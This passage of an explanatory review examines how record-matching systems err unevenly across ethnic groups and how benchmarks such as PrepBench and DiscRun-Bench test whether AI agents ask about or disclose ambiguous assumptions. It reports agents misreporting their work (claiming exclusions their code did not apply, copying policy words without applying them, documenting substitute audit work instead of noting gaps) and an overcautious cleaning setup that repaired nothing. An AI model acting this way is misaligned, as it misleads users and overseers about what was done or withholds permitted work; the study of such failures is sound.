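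The court had no reason to compare error rates between ethnic groups. But a system that uses only first and last names will mostly flag people with common names, especially names that are also common on the list. Hispanic customers would be at particular risk if the list contains many Latin American drug traffickers and the software drops second surnames.

### Tests on academics and airline passengers

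In *Through the Fairness Lens*, Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 matchers for both kinds of error. Five were neural networks, including Ditto, which uses a small language model from 2019. Seven used older statistical learning, and one used hand-written rules. The neural scores are now outdated, but the study shows how much an audit's result can depend on its design.

One test used 2,061 computer scientists working in China and 1,595 working in Germany. The researchers damaged a copy of each name by adding, removing or replacing random characters, and the matchers had to link the copy to the original. These are the results for six of them:

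| Matcher | Recall: China | Recall: Germany | Precision: China | Precision: Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (neural) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MCAN (neural) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| GNEM (neural) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

Ditto missed 41% of the true pairs from China and 15% of those from Germany. Shahbazi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of Chinese names in Latin letters, which makes a matcher sensitive to small differences. They give "Linlin phen", a damaged copy of LinLin Shen, as an example of a missed match. Ditto also merged Qingming Huang with Qing-Hu Huang.

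Similar names can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same names can put either group at a disadvantage, depending on the matcher. The random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, missed only 4% of the Chinese pairs and 11% of the German ones. Logistic regression also did better on the Chinese pairs.

The naive Bayes matcher was wrong in 97% of the matches it declared between Chinese academics, compared with 42% for German academics. It would still seem fair in an audit that counted only missed matches, because it found 99% of the true pairs in both groups.

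The gap in precision is less certain than it looks. To make the Chinese group larger, the researchers deleted 80% of the non-matching pairs that included somebody in Germany, so the matchers had about a fifth as many chances to make a false merge in the German group. If the deletion affected the test pairs, as it seems to have, Ditto would have made about five times as many false merges on the full German list. Its precision would have been about 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 for China. By the same calculation, the gap would reverse for MCAN and GNEM, and shrink but remain for naive Bayes. Recall needs no such correction because it depends only on true pairs.

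The test also covers only part of the problem with Chinese names. It groups people by where they work, not by ethnicity, and the errors in the records are random typing errors. The test doesn't include different romanizations, such as Xu and Hsu, or family names that come first in one list and last in another.

A second test used US criminal records to imitate an airline's no-fly list. Black people made up 52% of the list but 20% of the passengers. All the older statistical matchers the researchers could run on this data had perfect scores for both Black and white passengers. The neural matchers made more mistakes, and a larger share of their declared matches were wrong for Black passengers than for white passengers (31% against 22% for Ditto, and 19% against 5% for MCAN). The difference for DeepMatcher was only two points, which could easily be chance because the test contained about 475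 true pairs.

Ditto matched James Brown with "Samanthai Browne", both listed as African-American. Race was one of the three fields the matchers compared. Ditto joins all the fields into one piece of text, so the shared words for race may have outweighed the very different first names. A program that weights each field separately would have counted agreement on race very little, because millions of strangers share the same race.

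Common names also cause problems in real records. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) links people with US doctorates to authors on scientific papers. The share of possible name matches that were correct varied substantially with the apparent ethnicity of the name. The study attributes the ambiguity of East Asian names to how common and similar they are. Matches for African and Italian names were correct relatively often, so the disadvantage doesn't affect every minority.

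### Errors before the matcher compares anything

Blocking, the step that selects which pairs to compare, can also treat groups differently. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani, 2024) tested eight blocking methods on seven public datasets. The largest gap was 18 percentage points, from a method that kept 84.8% of the true pairs in the larger group and 66.7% in the smaller one.

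In one dataset, the smaller group was Microsoft products in an online catalogue. In others, it was printers, dance music or beers with "red" in the name. Only one dataset had groups based on people, and there the smaller group was publications with a woman's name among the authors. All eight methods kept a larger share of this group's true pairs than of the others, by 0.05 to 1.04 points. This result is reassuring but weak, because the dataset contained only 310 such pairs and academic databases rarely list the same paper under two surnames.

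The catalogue shows how blocking errors carry over. The 18-point gap remained even when the researchers assumed a perfect matcher after blocking. When they removed the field that defined the group, the gap grew in most cases, perhaps because the field had helped to bring true pairs together.

### Language models as matchers

Researchers have often tested language models on matching, but apparently no one has published a comparison of error rates between ethnic groups. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested matchers in 1,215 runs on nine datasets, which covered products, software, publications, books and films, but not people. Gopal and colleagues compared scripts rather than ethnic groups. Huyut separated Arabic from Cyrillic names only in the initial search, not in the models' decisions.

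Smith and colleagues' sanctions data would suit such an audit, since 38% of its pairs describe people. One pair is two men named Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list. They have different fathers, addresses and national identity numbers, but the rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1.

That matcher accepted about 62% of the pairs that analysts had labelled as different, partly because OpenSanctions, which runs it, sets a low threshold and has analysts check the results. GPT-4o accepted 4% and Claude Opus 4.5 under 3%. Strong models should therefore make far fewer false merges among people with common names. The results aren't broken down by the origin or frequency of names, so it's unclear whether the remaining mistakes mainly affect people such as the two Khalid Mehmoods.

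The standard prompt in that study instructs the model to treat two records as the same unless they contradict each other, and not to count missing information as evidence of a difference. This is sensible for a rare name. But half of the records have five or fewer filled fields, and two sparse records for different people called Khalid Mehmood may contain nothing that conflicts, so the model could treat them as the same person. The prompt in effect weights agreement on a common name the same as agreement on a rare one.

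### Hospital records

Health researchers have the best evidence on real people, because some records carry a trusted identifier. In England, a program called HESID linked each patient's hospital admissions without using names. It compared sex, date of birth, postcode, the patient's number at the hospital and the NHS number, which is meant to be unique to each person.

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested HESID on children's intensive care records, in which a national registry had already identified each patient. HESID missed 3,609 of 88,596 true links (4.1%) and made 176 false ones (0.2%). Both kinds of error were more common for children from Asian, Black and other minority groups than for white children.

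Of the 176 false links, 110 joined records that shared a sex, birth date and postcode but not an NHS number, often because one number was missing. Twins would fit this description, as would unrelated children born on the same day in one neighbourhood.

A missed link makes a returning patient look like a new one. In *Combining deterministic and probabilistic matching to reduce data linkage errors*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) report that missed links lowered the apparent readmission rate in their data by 3.8%, and that the distortion was particularly large for some groups, including ethnic minorities. A hospital that served many such patients could therefore appear better at preventing readmissions than it was.

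*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* points to missing NHS numbers as an explanation for the difference, which can't come from spelling because HESID ignores names. In 417,259 hospital records, the NHS number was missing more often for ethnic minorities, foreign patients and people with no fixed address. Without it, HESID had to rely on details such as the postcode, which changes when a person moves.

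So better records can also reduce errors without changing the matching rules. The NHS number was missing from 43.8% of records for people born in 1992, but from 0.7% for those born in 2012. The 1992 figure is especially high because the data didn't include those patients' births. HESID's rate of missed matches fell from 8.6% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2015. Adding a probabilistic step, which weighs partial agreement instead of requiring exact matches, reduced errors further for nearly all groups.

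A more recent study from Indiana, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, applied a version of Fellegi and Sunter's method to four sources, including newborn screening and death records. Two people reviewed each sampled pair by hand to decide whether it was a true match, and a further review settled disagreements. F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups and from 0.88 to 0.99 across ethnic groups. Because these ranges combine four databases of different quality, the difference between 0.85 and 0.99 isn't the gap between two groups in the same data. The ranges show that a matcher's accuracy can vary noticeably across combinations of group and database.

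### Wisconsin voters wrongly listed as movers

Wisconsin provides a rare check on errors in a voter roll. The state compares its roll with other government records to find people who may have moved, and sends them a postcard. In 2018, it listed those who didn't reply in special poll books. They could still vote at the address on the roll if they confirmed that they lived there, so a signature in one of these books shows that the state had probably flagged that voter by mistake.

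*The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) examined Wisconsin poll books that listed registered voters whom administrative records had flagged as possible movers and who hadn't answered a postcard asking them to confirm their address. At least 4% of them voted at the address where they were registered, which suggests they had been flagged by mistake. Minority voters on the list were twice as likely as white voters to do so.

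The 4% is a minimum because people who hadn't moved but didn't vote left no signature. If only half of the people who hadn't moved voted, the real error rate was 8%. The gap between groups may also be understated, because when minority voters have lower turnout, fewer of the mistakes about them are detected.

Wisconsin doesn't record voters' race, so the researchers had to infer it. The study also can't show which step caused each mistake. The state might have matched two people with similar names or used an outdated address for the right person, and either error went uncorrected if the voter missed the postcard. Unlike a deleted voter in West Bengal, a Wisconsin voter could correct the mistake at the polling station and vote immediately.

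### Homes that a map program can't find

Geocoding converts an address into a position on a map. Health agencies use it to find clusters of disease, and election offices use it to assign voters to districts. Many geocoders look up a street and estimate where a house number falls along it, so they work best where homes have numbers and streets have names.

In *Geographic bias related to geocoding in epidemiologic studies*, Oliver, Matthews and colleagues (2005) examined prostate cancer cases in Virginia from the 1990s. They knew the county for every patient, but could place only 74% in a census tract, a much smaller area. The failures were concentrated in the most rural counties. Among those counties, the ones with more older people and more people without a high school education had more failures. Leaving out the patients the geocoder couldn't place markedly changed the maps of the disease.

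The software is old, and digital maps have improved greatly since then, but the cause of the failures remains. Many homes on the Navajo Nation, in the American Southwest, have no street address. Residents may describe where they live by its distance from a highway or landmark, and collect their mail from a post-office box miles away.

When a geocoder fails on such an address, it leaves a gap that auditors can count. But if it falls back on the post office or the centre of the postcode, it returns a precise-looking position in the wrong place, and an audit that counts every returned position as a success would miss the error. A better measure is the distance from the returned position to the person's actual home, which requires a sample of homes with verified locations.

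### Cleaning and later predictions

Cleaning errors can also affect automated decisions based on the cleaned table. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested this on five public datasets. They repaired missing values, outliers and suspected labelling errors with common automatic methods, trained prediction models on the results, and compared the models' errors between sex, race and age groups. They ran more than 26,000 model evaluations.

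Cleaning usually had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. When it did affect fairness, it was more likely to reduce it than improve it. A method's effect often depended on the fairness measure and on how the researchers defined the groups, so the same cleaning step could look helpful by one measure and harmful by another.

The study also compared data quality between groups. Missing values were sometimes more common in disadvantaged groups, but poor data quality in general was not linked to group membership, which suggests that minority records are not always dirtier. These findings are consistent with the hospital evidence, where a specific missing identifier mattered.

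The cleaning methods were simple, such as filling a gap with the column's average. An agent that writes its own program might choose a better method, or it might make a more complicated assumption that is harder to detect. Guha and colleagues' method would still work, because it compares the predictions before and after cleaning, however the cleaning was done.

### Adjusting the weights or the scores

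If one set of weights is unfair, one remedy is to use several. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* tried this with English hospital records. It compared patient details from 10,000 admissions in each of three age groups with a national register of patients. Error rates differed by age, sex and ethnicity. In a simulation, weights that accounted for these differences reduced bias in estimated readmission rates.

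The Asian group had the lowest error rate in this study, although minority patients had more missed matches in the studies of HESID. One likely reason is that this study used NHS numbers to establish which records truly matched. This excluded patients without a number, who were more often from ethnic minorities, so the comparison left out some of the people with the highest risk of a missed match.

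Another approach adjusts the matcher's scores without changing the matcher itself. *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) presents two methods, one of which adjusts each group's scores until the groups have the same score distribution. This is similar to how Gopal and colleagues added a constant to the scores for Devanagari names, but it can change the shape of the distribution as well as its position. The method significantly reduced the differences between groups without much loss of accuracy.

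Making the score distributions identical can create new false merges or missed matches. If 10% of the compared pairs in one community are true matches and 2% in another, perhaps because members of the first visit the clinic more often, their scores should differ. Equalizing error rates on labelled pairs is safer, but it requires labels from every group. *FairEM360* (2024) is a tool for such audits, and it can combine several matchers to reduce the gaps it finds.

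All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. Treating records differently because of a person's race may also be illegal in some settings, even when done to correct an unfair result. Weights based on how common a name is or which script it uses avoid part of this difficulty.

### The trouble with group labels

Many lists don't record ethnicity, and the rest record it incompletely. English hospitals have had to collect it since the 1990s, yet it was known for only 41% of patients in 1997 and 85% in 2011, according to *Data Resource Profile*. An audit by ethnicity can't include patients whose ethnicity is unknown.

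Auditors often infer the group from a name instead. The standard American method, BISG, estimates a person's race from the racial make-up of their area and of people who share their surname. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BISG on Florida voters who had stated their own race. BISG correctly identified 86.8% of white voters but only 48.8% of Black voters and 48.5% of Asian voters. Gemini 3 Flash, which also used first names, correctly identified 88.4%, 81.7% and 72.8%, respectively.

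Such mistakes can hide part of a real gap. Suppose a matcher misses 10% of true matches for Black people and 2% for white people, the two groups are the same size, and all mislabelled people in each group are assigned to the other. BISG's error rates would put many white people in the "Black" group and even more Black people in the "white" group. An audit would then find miss rates of 8.3% for the "Black" group and 5.0% for the "white" group, a gap of 3.3 points instead of 8. With Gemini's labels, the gap would be 5.6 points.

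That calculation assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to matching errors, but the two may be connected. A surname that a clerk has spelled unusually is harder to match and may also be harder to assign to a group. If people with such surnames are mislabelled, the audit misses many of the errors it is meant to find. Dasanaike notes in other work that BISG also disproportionately labels members of minorities as white when they live in wealthier and more educated areas.

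Language models don't always improve the labels. *ℓBISG* (2026) tested lists of names that language models produced for each racial group. The results were mixed, and the list of Asian names included too many that weren't distinctively Asian. For Asian voters, estimates based on that list were less accurate than those from the standard method.

Models may also refuse to classify people by race. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) warns that a model that classifies easy names but declines ambiguous ones will appear highly accurate. An auditor who drops the unanswered names would remove the people whose names don't fit the usual patterns.

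An auditor can avoid some of these problems by asking a sample of people for their ethnicity, or by grouping records by features that software can count. For example, a company could compare error rates for people with one, two and four name parts, for common and rare surnames, and for names with several spellings in its records. This would show which naming conventions a system handles badly without anyone having to guess a person's ethnicity, but it wouldn't show whether the system discriminates against Muslims or Koreans.

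## Whether agents ask about conventions or report their assumptions: PrepBench and DiscRun-Bench

An audit finds matching errors only after a system has made them. An agent that is unsure of a convention can act earlier by asking the user before it changes anything or by stating its assumption with the result. PrepBench tests whether agents ask, and DiscRun-Bench tests whether they report their assumptions.

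*PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 306 tasks with 829 input tables. The tasks come from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a commercial tool for preparing data. Each task takes 3 to 18 steps, such as joining two tables, splitting a column or removing duplicates. Nearly half of the tasks need more than 100 lines of Python.

The paper's introductory example shows how much can depend on an unstated choice. A user asks an agent to merge two lists of conference registrations, normalize the dates, and compute the average fee for each quarter and subject track. The research track has two records for the first quarter. Jagadish paid 200 on 14 February, and JAGADISH paid 250 two days later. The average fee is

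- 250 if they are one person and the agent keeps the later record
- 200 if they are one person and the agent keeps the earlier record
- 225 if they are two people

The reference answer is 250, because the user wanted the latest record. An agent that kept the higher fee would also get 250, so a right answer doesn't prove that the agent applied the right rule.

PrepBench treats the choice between the two records as an ambiguity that the agent should raise with the user. But it counts the two ways of writing the name as a spelling variant in the data, which the agent should handle by itself. That is reasonable when only the capitalization differs, but it would be less reasonable for Vipin and Bipin, which may or may not refer to the same man.

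### A simulated user and a limited number of questions

For each task, Xu and colleagues wrote a clear version of the request with the help of GPT-5.1. They then listed the ambiguities in the original request and the intended answers. In the test, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the user. If the agent asks about an ambiguity on the list, the simulated user gives the recorded answer. It answers other specific questions from the reference code, and refuses requests for the whole solution, such as "Can you provide the prepared table?"

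The agent may ask up to 2.5 questions per listed ambiguity, with the total rounded up, so a task with six ambiguities allows 15 questions. The agent isn't told how many ambiguities there are, and it can stop asking at any time.

An F1 score measures the quality of the questions. Precision is the number of ambiguities the agent asked about, divided by the number of questions. Recall is the same number divided by all the ambiguities on the list. If there are six ambiguities and the agent asks nine questions that cover four of them, precision is 4/9, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.53. An agent that used all 15 questions and covered every ambiguity would score only 0.57, while one that asked only four questions, each about a different ambiguity, would score 0.80. Needless questions therefore lower the score a lot, and an agent that scores 0.5 hasn't necessarily missed half of the ambiguities.

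These are the results for six of the ten models. The figures without questions follow from the gains that Xu and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct code, no questions allowed | Correct code, questions allowed | Correct code, clear request | F1 for questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | about 30% | 54.9% | 85.3% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 25% | 53.3% | 74.8% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 24% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 0.51 |
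| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 17% | 44.8% | 65.4% | 0.46 |
| DevStral 2 | about 13% | 33.3% | 44.1% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | about 13% | 16.7% | 39.5% | 0.45 |

Ambiguity lowered GPT-5.1-Codex's score by about 56 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 25 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 46 points and recovered 28 by asking. Asking clearly helped, but both agents still did much worse than they would have with a clear request.

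Asking good questions didn't guarantee much better results. GPT-4o's questions scored almost as well as DeepSeek-V3.2's, but asking them improved its results by only 4 points, compared with 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o also failed most tasks when the request was clear, so it often couldn't have written the right code whatever the user answered.

Asking more questions didn't guarantee a larger gain. GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% of its question allowance and DevStral 2 used more than 95%. Based on these shares and the F1 scores, GPT-5.1-Codex must have asked about roughly 64% of the ambiguities and DevStral 2 about roughly 71%. DevStral 2 seems to have covered slightly more of them, but it gained only 20 points.

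GPT-5.1-Codex's lead on clear requests may partly reflect how the researchers wrote them. They gave each rewritten request to this model and accepted the request without further checks if the model's code produced the right table. After a failure, they revised the request only if they judged it still ambiguous. The wording may therefore suit GPT-5.1-Codex better than its rivals, a risk that Xu and colleagues acknowledge for models from the same family.

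The agents were worst at noticing ambiguity about how to align several tables. They tended to assume they knew which fields should connect the tables, and didn't ask. This is a bad sign for reconciling records, where the choice of fields largely determines which records are treated as the same person. However, such ambiguities made up only 8.2% of the total, so they had little influence on the overall scores. The agents were best at noticing unclear quantities, such as an "average price" that might or might not be weighted.

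### Doubtful dates fall between the two parts of PrepBench

Raw tables in 112 of PrepBench's 306 tasks contain irregularities. Of these, 34.0% (about 38) have values of one type in several formats, and 20.5% (about 23) have several spellings of the same thing. PrepBench scores these problems separately from ambiguity in the request. To test how agents handle irregular data, it gives them the clear request, doesn't let them ask questions, and checks whether their code produces the right table.

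This separation works for "N/A" and an empty cell, which usually both mean that a value is missing. But the researchers' example of mixed formats is a column containing 2020-01-02 and 09/04/2021. The second date could be 9 April or 4 September, and unless other rows show whether the day or the month comes first, the agent needs to ask somebody who knows the source. In the part of the test that allows questions, the simulated user could probably answer from the reference code. But the list of ambiguities leaves out problems caused by irregular data, so asking this sensible question would probably lower the agent's F1.

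PrepBench's checker for the final tables also ignores small numeric differences and differences in date format and spacing, so an agent can pass even if it writes 3 April 2024 in an unexpected format. This is fairer than the Austrian Post test, which marked "AT" as wrong because the list used "AUT". But it means PrepBench can't show whether an agent would have chosen the date format its user wanted.

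Agents can scan the full tables with code before they write the cleaning program. This raised accuracy by 10 points for GPT-5.1-Codex and by 0 to 4 points for seven other models, but lowered it by 3 points for DevStral 2 and 5 points for GPT-4o. The weaker models sometimes misread the results and cleaned too much. Counting the dates that can only be read as day first therefore helps only if the agent interprets the count correctly.

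If the agent neither asks nor explains, the user has to find its assumptions in the code. Xu and colleagues gave 16 people experienced in data preparation six proposed solutions, four of them wrong. They judged the solutions correctly 72.9% of the time when they saw code and 85.4% when they saw a diagram of the steps. Someone who called every solution wrong would have been right 67% of the time. The study is small, but it suggests that giving users the code isn't a good substitute for telling them about a doubtful choice.

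### How DiscRun-Bench scores a warning

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman introduced DiscRun-Bench to measure whether agents give such warnings, which the paper calls caveats. It has ten groups of tasks based on datasets about river flow, loans, food inspections and other subjects. Each dataset contains known hazards, such as mixed units, incomplete coverage or sources that disagree.

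One of their examples is a file that has one cell for each date, listing all the companies in the S&P 500 share index, separated by commas. An agent that expects one company per cell might extract only the first. Its table of monthly returns would look normal but track one company instead of the whole index.

A program compares the agent's data with known correct values and searches the agent's written answer for keywords that indicate a warning about each hazard. An agent passes only if its data is correct and it gives the required warnings. A good warning with wrong data counts as a partial success. So does correct data without the required warnings, which an ordinary accuracy score would give full credit.

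Each group also contains several versions of the same task. The bare request describes only the job, while most of the others name a hazard in the data. If an agent handles a hazard well when the prompt names it and overlooks it otherwise, the agent has the necessary skill but didn't look for the problem.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that Chen and Arifuzzaman studied most closely, mentioned 76% of the hazards it had to report in tasks whose prompts named them, and 57% in tasks whose prompts didn't.

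The models reported some hazards much more often than others. Haiku mentioned a units problem in 18 of 19 cases, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 19. But when a file's format didn't match its documentation, Haiku mentioned it in none of 18 cases and Sonnet in only 1 of 19. The models may have overlooked the mismatch, or noticed it and adapted their code without telling the user. Of the hazards tested, this one most resembles an undocumented date or name convention.

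### The loan registry

The DiscRun-Bench task closest to entity resolution uses a registry of loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to US businesses during the pandemic. The agent has to decide which entries refer to the same borrower, but the bare request doesn't specify a matching policy. Such a policy might specify whether "Smith Plumbing" and "Smith Plumbing LLC" at different addresses count as one business.

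Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 19 rounds exploring possible policies and partly succeeded, scoring 0.56. In two versions of the task with a hint, it got all the data right and passed in 11 and 16 rounds. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that a hint can both draw attention to a hazard and help the agent finish sooner by reducing the number of approaches it considers.

This comparison uses a single run of each version, and the model also passed the task with only a general instruction to clean and prepare the data. The result therefore illustrates how an open matching policy can use up an agent's effort, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

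The scoring also leaves out the most relevant assumption, the matching policy. In the bare version, the required caveats concern a dropped source and partial coverage. An agent could merge all the businesses called Smith Plumbing without disclosing that it matched them by name and still earn full marks for its caveats, though it might lose marks for the data.

### Planning helped much more than self-critique

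Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a different working procedure would draw out the missing warnings. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The model reads the task and writes down the goals, the files it will probably need and the topics its answer should cover.
2. The agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from the plan if the data contradicts it.
3. The model reviews the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
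4. If the review finds a fault, the agent tries again with corrections or refers the case to a person.

They ran Haiku with and without this procedure in 39 combinations of task and prompt, three times each.

| | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with the procedure | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required caveats given | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of runs passed | 46% | 62% | 67% |

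The rise in the caveat rate from 0.74 to 0.90 combines tasks that named the hazard with tasks that didn't. For unnamed hazards, the rate rose from 0.57 to 0.74, so the agent still gave no caveat for about a quarter of them. That is still a large improvement for a procedure that contains no information about the dataset.

The average score rose by about 25%, but much of this had nothing to do with hazards. Chen and Arifuzzaman divided the gain of 0.18 as follows:

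| Source | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Better first attempts after planning | +0.103 |
| More tolerant reading of the submitted answer | +0.087 |
| Retrying after self-critique | +0.011 |
| Tasks that went worse | −0.019 |

The second row corrects for a trivial formatting problem. In 22 of 147 runs without the procedure, Haiku put an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting, and the test software rejected it. The new procedure came with software that could read these answers. In a fair comparison, planning raised the score by about 0.10, or 14%, and self-critique added almost nothing.

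The formatting problem may also have exaggerated the gain in caveats, because a rejected answer could contain a good caveat. Chen and Arifuzzaman couldn't recalculate the caveat rate because they hadn't kept enough of the original output. Their planning and review prompts also shared some words with a few of the tasks, which could have distorted the gain. When they left those tasks out, the gain was still between 0.125 and 0.165.

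Other research supports the finding about self-critique. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a November test of current models as reviewers of coding work, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4%, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct ones, so it rejected right and wrong work at almost the same rate. A reviewer like this is unlikely to catch a silent assumption about dates, because the code runs and the result looks tidy.

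The procedure didn't help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o-mini filled its available memory with tool output. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up early when it had no plan, and worked aimlessly when it had one. Newer models have replaced all four in the study, so the exact rates are out of date. A user can still easily try the main idea, which is to have the agent list what its answer should cover before it starts work.

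### Warnings that only sound right

Anyone can repeat keyword scoring and get the same result. But an agent can use the right words without doing what they describe. In one food inspection task, GPT-4o-mini copied terms from the documentation into its explanation without applying the policy in its code. Keyword scoring may also miss a clear warning that is worded unusually.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes the same danger in business data. An agent may say it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them. Similarly, an agent cleaning a date column could report that it read all dates as day first when its code read some as month first. A test of caveats should therefore compare the stated assumption with what the code did.

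Neither PrepBench nor DiscRun-Bench contains a group of tasks about conventions for people's names. Splitting columns and removing duplicates are common steps in PrepBench, and some of its tables may well contain names that don't fit into separate first-name and surname fields. But there is no separate score for whether an agent asks which part of María José Carreño Quiñones is the surname, or mentions that Suparman's blank surname is correct.

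*Location Not Found* (2026) tests which country a model assumes when a factual question doesn't name one and the answer varies by country. Its dataset contains 2,156 place-specific questions and answers. The same approach could show which naming convention a model assumes when a table doesn't state one, though the benchmark doesn't involve tables or clarifying questions.

### Newer models still leave assumptions unstated

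In *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to build models that predict one column of a table. In one part of the test, the researchers renamed the intended column val_1 or val_2, gave the other name to a plausible decoy, and asked the agents to "predict value". The agents chose the decoy in 39% to 63% of the 51 tasks. Nothing identified the right column, so a guess would be wrong about half the time. More seriously, the agents flagged the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers, even though they sometimes acknowledged it while working.

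Letting agents ask a single question recovered much of the score they lost when the request was ambiguous. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 with the original request, 0.32 with the ambiguous one, and 0.52 with the ambiguous one when it could ask. A model that was always available and truthful answered the questions, so real users would probably help somewhat less.

Whether the agents asked depended on the prompt and on what information was missing. Under a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous columns and never asked about clear ones. But when the missing information was how the predictions would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked under the same kind of prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of tasks. An agent that asks about an unclear column name may therefore still say nothing about an unclear date order.

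*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ambiguous requests to search a database. The researchers kept only tasks the model could solve when given all the missing information, so its failures came mostly from ambiguity. On 171 such tasks, the model was right 22.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 74.3% of the time when it could explore the database and ask a simulated user questions.

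More than half of the model's correct answers relied on an assumption it had never checked with the user. The tasks contained 3.6 ambiguities on average, and the model asked about 2.6 of them. In 40.4% of tasks, it answered correctly but left at least one ambiguity unresolved, and in another 33.9%, it answered correctly after asking about all of them. The same guesses could be wrong for another table or another user.

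Asking the model to plan its questions helped, but it didn't always follow the plan. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, usually because it became confident after a few answers and skipped the rest. The researchers then moved the list of planned questions into separate software, which blocked the final answer until the model had asked each question or deliberately dropped it. The share of ambiguities the model asked about was 73.9% with no plan, 80.8% with a plan alone and 87.5% with the software. It was only 75.5% when the model checked its own draft for unverified assumptions.

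Asking about more ambiguities didn't always improve accuracy. On a second set of 225 tasks, the enforced list raised the share of ambiguities the model asked about from 68.6% to 84.6%, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. However, more of the correct answers were based on something the user had confirmed.

The most recent models also ask rarely, at least in web tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday and office tasks in a browser, with simulated users who often left out requirements. The models could ask up to five questions per run, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. These rates may not carry over to data cleaning, but they give no reason to assume that the newest agents will ask about a doubtful convention without prompting.

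In a task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests data agents on large company workflows, GPT-6 Astra found a gap in the data. It wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports an app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. The warning is better than silence because it lets a careful reader discover the problem. But it doesn't make the count more accurate, and anyone who receives only the number won't see the warning. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its extra-high effort setting, restored the missing records.

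Auditors who compared agents' work with their own for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) similarly found that some agents tended not to leave items open. When a procedure required transactions from after year-end that nobody had supplied, agents documented work on the current year's transactions instead of noting that they couldn't carry out the procedure.

### The cost of asking too much

Telling an agent to ask more questions can make it more accurate. When Li, Gong and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to ask two questions per task, it was right 64.9% of the time. With ten questions, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but about half of the questions in these longer interviews were wasted. On average, 2.9 were about noncritical details, and the simulated user couldn't answer another 1.8.

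Requiring an agent to ask questions can also lower its scores. In a further *PersonaCUABench* experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before it acted. Its score on the simulated users' requests didn't improve, going from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks that already had full instructions, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user's answers added constraints that weren't in the instructions.

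Prompts that encourage questions often produce trivial ones. On clear tasks in Stoisser and colleagues' test, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions about the column to predict were about style. A user who must answer several of these before each cleaning job may start approving whatever the agent suggests, including its assumption about surnames.

Too much caution can also leave the data uncleaned. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) compared seven set-ups on financial, clinical and environmental data. An agent could repair a value, flag it, leave it alone or refer it to a person. The most cautious set-up made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it made no direct repairs either. The cautious policy doesn't explain the absence of unsafe changes, because their rate was already zero before Fadlallah added it. A simple program without a language model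 was also better at finding the planted errors, with an F1 of 0.56 against 0.42.

An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares a policy of always asking with policies that allow a search beforehand, and tests them with GPT-6.1 Sol. The always-ask agents made no searches. Given dates from a single source, such an agent would ask the user whether the day or the month comes first, even when other rows already make the order clear. If a search doesn't settle the question, whether to ask depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

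Simulated users probably make asking look easier than it is. The *PersonaCUABench* paper cites an experiment that replaced simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their first requests than the people were. PrepBench's simulated user can also consult the reference code, so it can give the correct day and month order for every date. A person who inherited the merged list from the London and Boston clinics may not know which clinic a record came from.

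## Ways to record a doubtful convention instead of correcting it

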